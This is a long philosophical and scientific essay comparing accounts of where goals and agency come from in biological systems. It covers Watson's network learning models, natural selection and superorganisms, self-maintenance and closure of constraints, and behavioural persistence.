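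In their 2009 study, Watson and colleagues varied the strength of the links between groups and found that learning helped most at intermediate strengths. When these links were as strong as those within groups, the only resting configurations were the two best ones, so learning had nothing to improve. When they were very weak, the network with learning took almost as long to find the best configuration as the network without it, and finding it made little difference to the energy.

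The grouped network is also an easy case because the best configuration satisfies every link, so no agent has to lose. The 2011 study therefore also included a network of 120 agents with about eight random links each, on average half positive and half negative. Some links in such a network usually conflict. After 500 disturbances with learning, the most common resting configuration had a higher total utility than 99.56% of those found before. Individual agents may still have lost utility even though the total rose.

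### Ecosystems, genes and nerve cells

In *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks*, Watson, Mills and colleagues apply the idea to gene regulation, ecology and society. In each, a network shapes its members' behaviour and is shaped by it. Ecosystems are the most relevant to how a whole can form without already being a unit of selection. Watson cites a model by Power and colleagues in which species evolve and their interactions change. Selection acts only on individuals within each species, not between groups or competing ecosystems, yet the community gets better at resolving the constraints among its members.

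Hebbian changes also occur when selection acts on a whole network, as it does on an organism's gene network. Mutations that strengthen the connection between two traits benefit an organism that needs those traits together. Watson, Mills and Buckley use this to interpret earlier simulations of evolving networks, which adapted unusually quickly to new environments that resembled past ones. But these simulations assume an organism that reproduces, so they are evidence about how organisms evolve, not about how groups of cells first became organisms.

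Learned relationships can also affect when parts act, as in the model by Tissot and colleagues in *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*. A group that moves together can respond to outside signals too weak to move any member alone. In the four-part example, a pair that flipped as a unit could go straight from −3 to −5. According to Watson, this mechanism solves some problems much better than the other models do.

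Other studies have tested how much the effect depends on the details of the Hopfield network. *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) reproduces it with spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses as real nerve cells do. It concludes that the effect doesn't depend on the usual simplifications, although more realistic networks would need further work. *Scaling up the self-optimization model by means of on-the-fly computation of weights* (2022) extends the method to larger networks. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks designed to solve* (2023) shows how to translate any problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions into link strengths, and mentions an analogous model of coevolving species that can solve Sudoku puzzles. These are all computer models, so they support the claim that the mechanism can work but do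 not show that any living system became organised this way.

### Learning without interests

In all these models, a learning rule, natural selection or the agents' pursuit of utility already favours certain changes to the links. Buckley and colleagues used masses and springs because they wanted to do without any of these. They call the resulting process natural induction and present it as a source of adaptation distinct from natural selection.

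If *r* is a spring's current length and *l* its natural length, then *l* changes at a rate proportional to *r* − *l*. The natural length therefore increases when the spring is stretched and decreases when it is compressed. This lowers the same energy that the masses lower when they move, but the springs adjust to the masses more slowly than the masses adjust to the springs. As with Hebb's rule, the links change to fit the current configuration, but here they do so only because the material yields.

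After the experiments with 300 masses, Buckley and colleagues tried a version in which each variable could take only two values, as in a Hopfield network. They used springs to represent the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sets so that the links between the sets have the greatest total strength. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large case of this problem quickly. In eight of ten runs, the energy reached with learning was more than four standard deviations from the average without it. This measures the improvement over letting the system settle without learning, not how close the system came to the best division.

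The cybernetician Ross Ashby had earlier described systems that, under stress, rewire themselves at random and stop at the first arrangement good enough to relieve it. Buckley and colleagues point out that Ashby's mechanism explains how a system becomes stable, but not how it gets better at finding configurations that beat the nearest local optimum.

If natural induction works as described, and we treat low energy as the masses' goal, an organisation that serves the parts can arise before any selection for it. This is the main reason the spring example is useful to Watson. However, Buckley and colleagues say that success depends on whether the learning system's structure suits the problem, so not every yielding material will improve in this way.

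### The conditions it depends on

For the mechanism to work, the parts must settle quickly compared with the time between disturbances, and many disturbances must occur before the links change much. Without disturbances, the links adapt to the first resting configuration, as they did in the experiment with 15 masses.

In the simulations by Watson, Mills and Buckley, each disturbance randomises every state. They expect smaller disturbances to work too, provided that the system still reaches different resting configurations. Populations that spread to different places might not need disturbances, since they could settle into several configurations at once. For a group of cells becoming an organism, one would have to show that something in its surroundings disturbed it often enough but not too often.

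The simulations with agents also assume that links are symmetric, meaning that each link contributes the same amount to both agents' utilities. Links between predators and prey are not symmetric, and their interactions can produce endless cycles or chaos instead of resting configurations. Watson, Mills and Buckley leave these cases for further work, but they show that self-interested changes push both directions of a link the same way, so an asymmetric link will eventually have the same sign in both directions if the agents can change it enough.

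Even with symmetric links, learning can only lead the system to configurations where it would already come to rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Mutual betrayal is the only resting configuration, so learning to return to it neither helps nor harms the players. If the best configuration for the parts is not stable under the original constraints, self-interested changes to the links cannot enlarge its basin.

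When learning does succeed, it may go too far for a living system. As the links keep growing, the network eventually has only one resting configuration, or that configuration and its mirror image. This is ideal for solving one fixed problem, but an animal's cells have to respond differently to a wound and to a meal, and a network that always settles into the same configuration cannot do this.

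## The view that goals come from natural selection

In simulations by Buckley and colleagues, springs helped masses reach low energies, although no process had selected the springs for doing so. Someone who thinks goals come from natural selection can accept this result and still deny that the system had a goal, because an effect can be useful without being a purpose. For example, rain helps frogs by filling ponds, but it does not fall in order to help them.

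On the selection view, an outcome is a system's goal if the system inherited a tendency to bring it about, and that tendency led the system's ancestors to leave more descendants. A whole has goals of its own only if selection acted on wholes of that kind. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) regards explaining purpose as a central feature of Darwin's theory.

### Telling a goal from an outcome

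A stem cell normally turns into a specialised cell, but some stem cells die first. An observer could say that such a cell failed to reach its goal, or that dying was its goal. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne use this case to argue that attributing goals is circular if it rests only on what a system ends up doing, so some other detectable feature has to tie the system to the goal. People can report their intentions, but cells and plants cannot, and DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anything except a history of selection can replace such reports.

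Their best example is *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. An observer watching one male cannot tell whether he is pursuing a goal or destroying himself, but comparing how many offspring frantic and restrained males leave can show whether the behaviour is adaptive.

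A history of selection also explains how a system can have a goal and miss it. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. On the selection view, this is an error because selection favoured their ancestors for laying eggs in water. If we judged only by the insects' behaviour, we would conclude that the shiny surface was their goal, and we would have no norm by which to call it a mistake.

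The norm set by natural selection is not always precise. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that rise and sink each day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. Selection probably favoured this behaviour for something that goes along with constant light, such as avoiding predators, even though constant light looks like the goal. Okasha adds that when one effect leads to another and both raise fitness, which one we single out is partly a matter of convention.

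Philip Ball objects that selection does not explain how goal-directed behaviour works. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he points out that nobody would explain vision by selection alone, without optics or neuroscience. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares likewise gives us little idea of when a particular fox will give up. But Ball also writes that evolution introduces goals. He therefore disagrees with DiFrisco and Gawne about whether "agency" is a useful name for what evolution produced, but much less about where goals come from.

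DiFrisco and Gawne also object to treating agency as a matter of degree, as Watson does. The wingless ancestors of birds could not fly at all, and saying that they flew to a lesser degree would not help to explain flight. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco calls agency a psychological concept that people traditionally use for human behaviour. This is a good objection to anyone who explains human purposes by saying that bacteria have weaker ones. It has less force against Watson's scale, which compares a whole with its own parts and does not try to explain human purposes.

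### Unity of purpose

Selection acts on traits, and each trait can have its own function. A meerkat's alarm call has a function, but we say that the meerkat, not the call, wants to warn its companions. Okasha argues that moving from a trait's function to an animal's goal requires unity of purpose, meaning that the animal's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Without this unity, we can still explain each trait by selection, but we cannot describe the animal as an agent that pursues a goal.

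In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, whereas the fly's courtship serves the fly's own reproduction. Similarly, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke forages like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

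Most organisms have evolved ways of suppressing such conflicts. For instance, cell division normally gives each chromosome of a pair an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, and some cells destroy themselves when they threaten the body. Okasha considers talk of an organism's goals metaphorical in this context but still useful, because it captures a real fact about how well the organism's traits fit together. On the selection view, then, a whole has a goal only when its parts have evolved to serve one end, so competition among them must be weak or absent.

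### When a group maximises its fitness

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) state such a condition mathematically for groups. A superorganism is a group, such as an ant colony, that biologists regard as an organism. Gardner and Grafen distinguish group selection, in which gene frequencies change because some groups reproduce more than others, from group adaptation, in which selection shapes groups as if each were trying to maximise its own reproduction. Group selection can occur without group adaptation.

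They start from an equation by George Price, which divides the expected change in the frequency of a gene into two parts:

Δ*p* = cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + average of cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)

For a single gene, *p*ᵢⱼ is 1 if member *j* of group *i* carries it and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢⱼ is that member's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. The averages of these over group *i* are *p*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ. The first covariance is positive if groups with a higher proportion of carriers reproduce more. The second compares members of the same group, and is negative if carriers are expected to have fewer offspring than their groupmates.

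The two parts can conflict. Suppose eight animals live in two groups of four, and half of them carry a gene for helping, which offspring inherit from their only parent. Each animal has four offspring, plus one for every helper in its group, but helpers have two fewer. One group has three helpers, who have five offspring each, while its fourth member has seven. In the other group, the single helper has three offspring and the rest have five each. The group with more helpers does better, averaging 5.5 offspring per animal against 4.5. But only 18 of the 40 offspring are helpers, so the share of helpers falls from 50% to 45%.

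| Arrangement | Between groups | Within groups | Change in helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, members compete | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| Mixed groups, all members have equally many offspring | +0.025 | 0 | +0.025 |
| One group of helpers, one without any | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

If the members compete, helping does not spread, contrary to what we would expect if groups tried to maximise their output. The gene spreads in the other two cases because no member can do better than its groupmates. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank 2003) explains that members who cannot gain at their neighbours' expense can increase their own success only by making the group more productive.

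Helping can spread even when groupmates are only partly equal. In the example, the gene becomes more common once more than two-thirds of the differences between groupmates disappear. Selection between groups is then stronger than selection within them, which some biologists have used as the criterion for a superorganism. This case doesn't meet Gardner and Grafen's stricter condition, because members can still gain from traits that harm the group.

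They describe each group as an agent whose strategy is its observable traits and whose objective is its expected reproductive success. They then test six links between this description and the action of selection. One is that if every group already does as well as any group could, no new gene can spread. Another is that if all groups fall equally short of the best, some new gene can spread. A third is that if selection has nothing left to change and no new gene could spread, every group must be doing its best.

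All six links hold if the members of each group are genetically identical clones. Four hold if the members differ genetically but competition among them is fully repressed. Such groups may be stuck at a local optimum, where no new gene can spread even though the group could do better. This can happen if an improvement requires several members to carry the gene, because a new gene starts out in only one of them, whereas in a clonal group all the members carry it together. None of the six links holds for groups in general.

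One can dispute whether clonality is a clearer case of group adaptation than repressed competition. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding the links, which lead to different answers.

### Bodies, herds and insect colonies

An animal's cells normally descend from one fertilised egg, so they are nearly clones. A muscle cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the eggs or sperm carry almost exactly the same genes. Selection can therefore favour genes that make muscle cells help the body reproduce, and on this view that makes reproduction the body's goal. Mutations make tumour cells genetically different from their neighbours, and tumour cells can multiply in ways that harm the body, so the body's cells no longer all serve that goal.

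Deer in a herd are not clones, and some can leave more offspring than others. Herds with many watchful members may do better than other herds, but Gardner and Grafen's result gives no reason to regard the herd as trying to reproduce. Its members may still help one another, because selection favours individuals that act as if maximising their inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are to it.

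Colonies of ants and bees are harder to classify, because their workers are usually not clones of the queen and do not reproduce as much as she does. The 2009 analysis did not cover groups with such fixed classes, although the biologist William Morton Wheeler had introduced the word "superorganism" for these colonies in 1911. Twyman and Gardner (2026) address them in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, which models colonies of one queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. Since only the queen reproduces, all selection is between colonies.

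If the queen's genes determine the colony's traits, all six links hold. If the workers' genes determine these traits, alone or together with the queen's, selection between colonies is guaranteed to change gene frequencies only if the queen and workers are related, because a sterile worker's genes reach the next generation only as copies that the queen carries. The selection view can therefore treat some colonies as agents even though their members are genetically different. Both models assume that groups do not interact, so they apply less well to colonies that raid or rob each other.

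### Who made the whole a unit?

Watson first replies to the selection view by returning to evolutionary transitions in individuality, arguing that the body's fitness cannot explain the organisation that first made the body something selection could act on.

Gardner and Grafen's own results support him. They conclude that policing, by which members of a group suppress competition among themselves, cannot be a group adaptation. Honeybee workers, for example, police one another by eating eggs that other workers have laid. A group is not yet an agent while its members compete, so it has no goal that could explain why policing begins, and once competition has ended there is none left to suppress.

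But a defender of selection can explain policing without appealing to the group's goal. A worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for the queen's offspring, to which she may be more closely related, so policing can raise her inclusive fitness. Selection among cells may likewise favour traits that reduce competition, until selection among groups of cells can take over. This isn't circular, because the cells' fitness explains how the body became a unit, and the body's fitness explains what selection did to it afterwards. Watson's argument is decisive only against explanations of the origin of bodies that appeal to what was good for bodies.

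The two views still disagree about groups that have not completed this change. In the example with competing helpers, members of the group with three helpers have 5.5 offspring on average, compared with four in a group with no helpers. If we treat helping as part of the group's organisation and reproduction as each member's goal, the group scores above zero on Watson's scale. On the selection view, the group has no goal, and selection is eliminating the helping that makes it productive. Watson's score measures how well an arrangement serves the parts now, and a positive score does not imply that the arrangement will last.

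### Two networks that pass the same test

Watson also argues that selection leaves a whole's organisation undetermined even after the whole has become a unit. A gene that makes the eye more sensitive to light may spread because its carriers see predators sooner, but the same gene may be a burden in an animal that lives underground. We can explain why selection favoured one part if we hold the others fixed, but the others evolved too, and their value may have depended on the first.

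He makes the point precise with a small neural network. It has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. Its output should be on if exactly one input is 1 and off otherwise, a function called exclusive-or. Each unit in the network turns on if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

One unit cannot compute this function. Suppose it turns on when *a*A + *b*B > *t*. To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs a threshold *t* of at least 0. To turn on for either input alone, it needs *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are 1.

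Two hidden units between the inputs and the output can solve the problem in structurally different ways. We illustrate two of Watson's solutions with simple numbers of our own. In the difference network, the first hidden unit turns on if B − A > 0.5, the second turns on if A − B > 0.5, and the output turns on if either of them does. In the sum network, the first hidden unit turns on if A + B > 0.5, the second turns on if A + B < 1.5, and the output turns on only if both do.

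| A, B | Correct output | Difference network: hidden units, output | Sum network: hidden units, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | off and off, off | off and on, off |
| 0, 1 | on | on and off, on | on and on, on |
| 1, 0 | on | off and on, on | on and on, on |
| 1, 1 | off | off and off, off | on and off, off |
| 0.5, 0.5 | not specified | off and off, off | on and on, on |

Both networks are correct on the first four rows, which are the training cases, but we can't infer anything from this about what either hidden unit does. A single unit can compute eight functions that depend on both of its two on-off inputs, and Watson notes that a given hidden unit could compute any of them in a network that passes the test.

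The two networks give opposite answers for the new input in the last row. If A and B can take any value between 0 and 1, the networks disagree on exactly half of all possible inputs. Training therefore determines neither how a network works inside nor how it will generalise to new inputs.

Watson describes how training reaches one solution rather than another. If the first hidden unit happens to drift towards responding to B without A, training pushes the second towards responding to A without B, producing the difference network. If the first drifts towards responding to either input, the second comes to exclude the case where both are on. Each unit's role depends on the other's, so Watson attributes the result to "the history of the system, the whole system, and nothing but the system".

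### Contingent history or a goal of its own

This conclusion is too strong as a claim about causes. Watson himself says the process is sensitive to initial conditions, so a slight difference in the starting strength of one connection can determine which network forms. He replies that the starting differences account for very little of the final ones. But they can still determine the outcome, just as a breath of wind can determine which side of a ridge a ball rolls down. The example does show that we cannot explain one hidden unit's role by its own history without considering the other unit's history.

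Under-determination also does not show that the network has a goal. The four training cases do not determine whether the output should be on or off at (0.5, 0.5), so neither answer is better than the other. Watson himself requires an agent's behaviour to be better, not merely different. The hidden units have no goals in this example, and Watson acknowledges that the network is learning a given function without resolving constraints among its parts. He uses the example to argue that a system can have behaviour of its own, and only afterwards asks whether such behaviour is goal-directed. Under-determination thus shows that the organisation has a contingent history in which the parts shaped one another, but the resulting behaviour counts as pursuing a goal only if a norm comes from somewhere else.

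Natural selection can supply a goal even in situations that an organism's ancestors never met. Suppose A and B are the concentrations of two chemicals, and a bacterium swims towards their source when its network's output is on. Its ancestors found food wherever exactly one of the chemicals was present. When a half-and-half mixture appears for the first time, a bacterium with the sum network approaches it and one with the difference network does not. If the mixture is nutritious, approaching it is a success, because selection favoured the ancestors for finding food, not for computing exclusive-or. If such mixtures become common, selection will begin to favour one network over the other.

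A defender can therefore admit that selection does not explain every detail of an organism's structure. DiFrisco and Gawne allow for mutation, chance changes in gene frequency and limits on how organisms can develop. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, reports that people commonly combine selection-based accounts of function with externalism, the doctrine that selection is the only adaptive force in evolution. But a defender of the selection view of goals does not need externalism. They have to explain why finding food is a goal, and can use chance and development to explain why one lineage finds food by sums and another by differences.

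Watson's argument is stronger when organisms do well in conditions their ancestors never met. Selection on past cases cannot explain this by itself, because many organisations that handled those cases equally well would fail on new ones. The simulated gene networks that adapted unusually quickly to new environments are an example, because their organisation helps explain the course evolution took. But selection on whole organisms produced these networks and determines which of their new forms count as improvements.

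The views differ most clearly where selection has never acted on the whole. Watson mentions clusters of skin cells that swim freely, a behaviour that is not part of their evolutionary history. On the selection view, the cells have inherited capacities that evolved for other uses, and the cluster has no goal of swimming anywhere. On Watson's view, the cluster may be an agent. As with the tubules that keep their diameter, this depends on how the cells fare, which Watson does not assess.

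## The view that goals come from self-maintenance

A swimming cluster of skin cells did not descend from other clusters, so natural selection gives it no goals of its own. But it may still have something at stake now, because it will fall apart unless its cells maintain it. On the self-maintenance view, a system has norms of its own only if its activity sustains the conditions of its existence. Anything that helps sustain those conditions is a success for the system, and anything that undermines them is a failure.

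Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use this idea to explain what the parts of organisms are for. The heart's pumping helps keep the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Pumping therefore helps explain why the heart still exists, and it sets a standard that a weak heart fails to meet. The heart also makes a sound, but the body does not depend on it. This account refers only to how the body works today, so it implies that if an exact copy of an animal formed by chance, its heart would be for pumping blood. On the selection view, that heart would not be for anything.

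### Closure of constraints

Many things help to keep themselves going without seeming to have goals. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air by heating the air around it. *A Matter of Time* gives the flame, the hurricane, the thermostat and the cell as examples of systems with stable or recurrent behaviour, and rejects persistence as a sufficient test of agency because all four would pass it. Defenders of the self-maintenance view therefore look for a more specific kind of self-maintenance.

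In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as the breakdown of sugar in a cell. A constraint channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Over hours or days, however, the enzyme wears out, and the cell has to replace it.

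A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on others in the set and helps maintain others. A much simplified cell might have only three constraints: a membrane, ribosomes and an enzyme. The membrane holds the cell's raw materials together. The ribosomes, which build proteins, use these materials to make the enzyme, and the enzyme makes the fatty molecules that renew the membrane. If any one of the three disappears, the other two eventually stop working. The cell still takes in food and gives off heat, so it is closed only in how its constraints depend on one another. Moreno and Mossio (2015), in *Biological Autonomy*, therefore describe an organism as an open regime of processes together with a closed regime of constraints.

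Closure also determines where a system ends. The cell needs the sugar in the water around it but does not maintain the supply, so the sugar is part of its environment.

A circle of causes is not enough for closure. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and seawater evaporates to form clouds, but sunlight and gravity drive this cycle, and the cycle maintains neither of them. Mossio and Bich (2014) describe such circles as chains of transformations in which the whole plays no role in specifying what happens. A candle flame is a harder case, because its updraught channels the burning that sustains the updraught. However, Mossio and colleagues also require a self-maintaining system to be differentiated, with parts that make different contributions, and a flame has hardly any such parts.

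### From self-maintenance to action

A system could maintain itself without doing anything that we would call acting. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) therefore sets three conditions for agency. The system must be distinct from its environment (individuality). It must itself be a source of its interactions with the environment (asymmetry), as a bacterium is when it swims but not when it drifts in a current. It must also regulate its activity according to norms (normativity), as a bacterium does if it changes direction when food becomes scarcer.

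Barandiaran and colleagues combine these conditions by defining an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with the environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They conclude that even very simple precursors of cells can be agents, and they do not restrict agency to living things.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, uses the bacterium's flagellum, a rotating tail, to illustrate how such regulation fits into closure. The flagellum is one of the cell's constraints, and it moves the cell towards the food the cell needs to maintain the others. Fulda accepts that this gives agency a place in the physical world, but objects that the view ties goals too closely to existence. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, although it will not die as a result. If its goals are only the effects it needs to exist, it is hard to see what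 it has failed at.

A defender could reply that the animal depends on catching insects in general, so a single miss is a failure in an activity that keeps it alive. This reply does not work for male *Antechinus*, small marsupials that mate so frantically that they die. No male depends on this behaviour for its own existence, so the mating season is a failure by the standard of self-maintenance, though it is a success on the selection view. A defender could say that the lineage maintains itself, but then the norm again comes from survival and reproduction across generations.

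Fulda also objects that an action isn't the right one just because it is necessary for survival. A bacterium can often reach sugar by several routes, so it doesn't need any particular one. Yet given where the sugar is, only some movements are appropriate. Fulda concludes that closure explains what agents are made of, but that we also have to look at how organisms respond to their surroundings to explain why they do one thing rather than another.

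### What survives a random move

Bourrat and Barron test whether an entity is a candidate for having goals by imagining that it is taken out of its biologically normal environment (the conditions and things it usually interacts with) and put back at a random place there. The entity passes if it can still maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce. If it fails, it is better to ascribe any goals to the larger system it belongs to. The test does not require tracing constraints.

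| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | The cell will not copy it without a suitable starting site nearby, and may destroy it outside the nucleus | No |
| Cell | Single-celled organisms do well; many body cells survive for a time, but some, such as long motor neurons, do not | Often |
| Tissue | It usually dies without a sufficient blood supply, although very small grafts may do better | Generally not |
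| Organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it to the vessels and nerves that sustain it | Usually not |
| Organism | It usually survives and can reproduce | Usually |
| Honeybee colony | It continues to develop and reproduce, as beekeepers find when they move whole hives | Yes |

Retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that can be copied into new places in the genome, have a stronger case than ordinary genes. Some encode the proteins needed for this copying, so they can multiply within a cell, and Bourrat and Barron count them as candidates. Others lack these instructions and can multiply only if the first kind supplies the proteins, so they are candidates only in cells where those proteins are present.

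Organoids, which are small structures that researchers grow from stem cells, seem to contradict the conclusion about organs because they have some features of a real organ but live outside any body. Bourrat and Barron reply that the relevant environment for an organoid is the laboratory, and that an organoid placed at a random spot in a laboratory would die.

This reply depends on how widely we draw the environment. An organoid placed at random in its own dish of nutrient fluid would probably survive. If we took the Earth's whole surface as the human environment, a person placed there at random would most likely land in the sea. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They compare it to a well-known problem about probability, in which someone's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether we class them as a smoker, a Norwegian or an athlete. They know of no general solution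 and rely on biologists' ordinary judgments.

The self-maintenance test is most informative when a part fails and the whole passes. A liver cannot sustain itself but an animal can, so by this test any goal belongs to the animal. The test is less helpful for a cell and its body, because both may pass.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use self-maintenance to define a graded measure of meaningful information. A system carries information about its environment whenever its state is correlated with the environment's. They call this information semantic, or meaningful for the system, if the system needs it to maintain its existence.

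They test this by scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings and seeing how the system fares. Some birds store food in a forest and remember where it is. If someone moved these birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them crumble any faster, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air would be in much the same state an hour later. A hurricane draws energy from its surroundings as a bird does, but it hardly relies on information about them. This difference is a reason to rank the bird above the hurricane without referring to the bird's ancestors.

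In the formal version, *V* is the system's viability, a number for how far it still exists at some chosen later time. The value of its information is

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

The scrambled case keeps the same mix of systems and the same mix of environments but pairs them at random. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as negative entropy:

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at the chosen time. Entropy is high when a system could be in a great many states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a system with high entropy is almost certainly not alive.

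In an invented example, food is in one of two places, each equally likely, and an animal has time to visit only one. If it eats, it ends up in a single living state. If not, it dies and decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states. An animal that remembers where the food is always survives, so its entropy is 0. With scrambled memories, it survives half the time, and its entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. The one bit of information in its memory is therefore worth 6 bits of viability.

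Only some of an agent's information about food may be meaningful. In a model by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food. This is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. But the agent can eat food up to one step away, so it does not need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits are meaningful. In another version, the agent uses its knowledge to move away from the food. The information then has negative value, so the measure can represent a mistake.

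The result depends on how the researcher defines viability. If the animal in the two-place example always froze into the same dead state instead of decaying, scrambling would still kill it half the time. But the entropy would be only 1 bit, so the memory would appear to be worth much less. Defining viability as the probability of being alive would avoid this, but then we would have to specify which states count as living, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that this is extremely difficult even for a bacterium. They accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that theirs applies to any physical system and that staying in existence is a precondition for almost any other goal.

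They suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has semantic information. In principle, we could calculate this for a cell and for the body it belongs to without first giving the cell any goals, which Watson's definition does not allow. The comparison would need some care, since the value of information in bits could be higher for the body simply because a larger system has more ways to decay.

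### Surprise and frustration

Friston's work on free energy also connects information with staying in existence. In his theory, a system's surprise is high when it senses something that its model of the world makes improbable. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. Roughly, a fish survives by avoiding conditions that would be surprising for a fish, such as dry land.

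Watson measures frustration among the parts rather than surprise, so a system can do well by one measure and badly by the other. In the four-part network from earlier, the opposed pairs were stuck at an energy of −3, although −5 was possible. If the network had a model that correctly predicted it would stay at −3, there would be no surprise, but its parts would be just as frustrated.

Defenders of self-maintenance object to free energy for a different reason. According to *A Matter of Time*, the same kind of probabilistic description may fit a pendulum, a power grid, a candle and an organism. We cannot tell from this description alone which of them produce their own boundaries and constraints, and on the self-maintenance view only systems that do so could have norms of their own.

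### An organ, a body and a team

On the self-maintenance view, a heart has a function but no goals of its own. It ought to pump because of what pumping contributes to the body. Watson leaves that explanation to whoever applies his definition to organs. But we can also treat the heart as a whole made of cells. If its muscle cells live longer in a heart than in some looser arrangement, the heart scores above zero on Watson's scale, even though it would fail Bourrat and Barron's test. The two results are compatible because the scale only compares the heart with its cells.

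A healthy body does well on both views, but a body with a tumour can do well on Watson's scale while doing badly on the self-maintenance view. A growing tumour may increase the number of living cells in the body, so the body's score on Watson's scale rises if we measure the cells' success by their number after a month. The score falls if we count after several years, when the tumour may have killed the body and all its cells. The self-maintenance view doesn't require choosing a date, because the tumour harms the body as soon as it damages what keeps the body going.

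The views differ most over groups that do not last. Suppose four drivers find a fallen tree across the road that none of them can move alone, so they lift it together and drive home. Each gets what they wanted because of how they worked together, so on Watson's scale the team should score well above four drivers pulling in different directions. On the self-maintenance view, the team is presumably not an agent, because nothing it does keeps it in existence, and its success ends it. If we define viability as the team staying together, the drivers' knowledge of how to move the tree would even have negative value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, since a more ignorant team would last longer. Staying in existence may be a precondition for most goals, but this team needs to exist only for the few minutes it takes to move the tree.

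In *I Act Therefore I Live*, Tomczyk argues that systems containing people can qualify as agents under the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, because those conditions do not include being alive. A lasting group, such as a company that hires replacements for those who leave and earns the money to pay them, might meet these conditions.

But a group can also sustain itself at its members' expense. Suppose an army conscripts people to replace the soldiers it loses, and uses them to hold the territory it conscripts from. It maintains the conditions of its existence, so it may count as an agent on the self-maintenance view. If the soldiers' goal is to stay alive, and they would be safer at home, the army scores below zero on Watson's scale. Unlike self-maintenance alone, his definition can distinguish an organisation that serves its parts from one that merely uses them.

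The self-maintenance view can explain how norms arise where there were none before. The molecules in a simple precursor of a cell have no goals, but the precursor can succeed or fail at maintaining itself. Watson's definition cannot account for this case because it requires parts that already have goals. The two ideas can be combined in a body, where each cell maintains itself and so has a goal against which we can judge what the body does for it. The masses in the spring experiments do not maintain themselves, so any goals they have must come from something else.

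## The view that goals are read off behaviour

The four drivers who lifted a fallen tree formed a team that had no ancestors and did nothing to keep itself in existence. But if the tree had slipped, they would have taken a new grip and lifted again. On the behavioural view, this tendency is enough to give the team the goal of clearing the road, because a system's goals depend on how it responds to obstacles, not on where it came from or how its parts fare.

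### Persistence and plasticity

Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, Babcock and McShea name two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Their main example is a dung beetle that takes a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle gets away wherever it starts, and obstacles deflect it only briefly.

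*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin of attraction. A ball at the bottom of a bowl meets this definition, so Heylighen excludes it by considering only systems that are far from equilibrium, as living things are. The paper objects that this restriction also excludes the creature-like patterns in Lenia, a simulated world without an explicit energy variable, although they meet many of the usual criteria. It favours a single scale based on the complexity of a system's attractors, which would include the ball.

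The earlier experiment with 15 masses shows that these marks do not depend on what is good for the parts. Once the springs had given way, the system returned to an arbitrarily chosen configuration from almost any starting point, so it had become strongly goal-directed as measured by the size of its basin. Under Watson's definition, it had become more of an agent only if that configuration was also better for the masses.

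On the behavioural view, an observer can recognise when a system fails to reach a goal, but the system's persistence does not help the observer recognise a mistaken goal. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, and one of them might well fly back if someone brushed it off, which would suggest that the bonnet was its goal.

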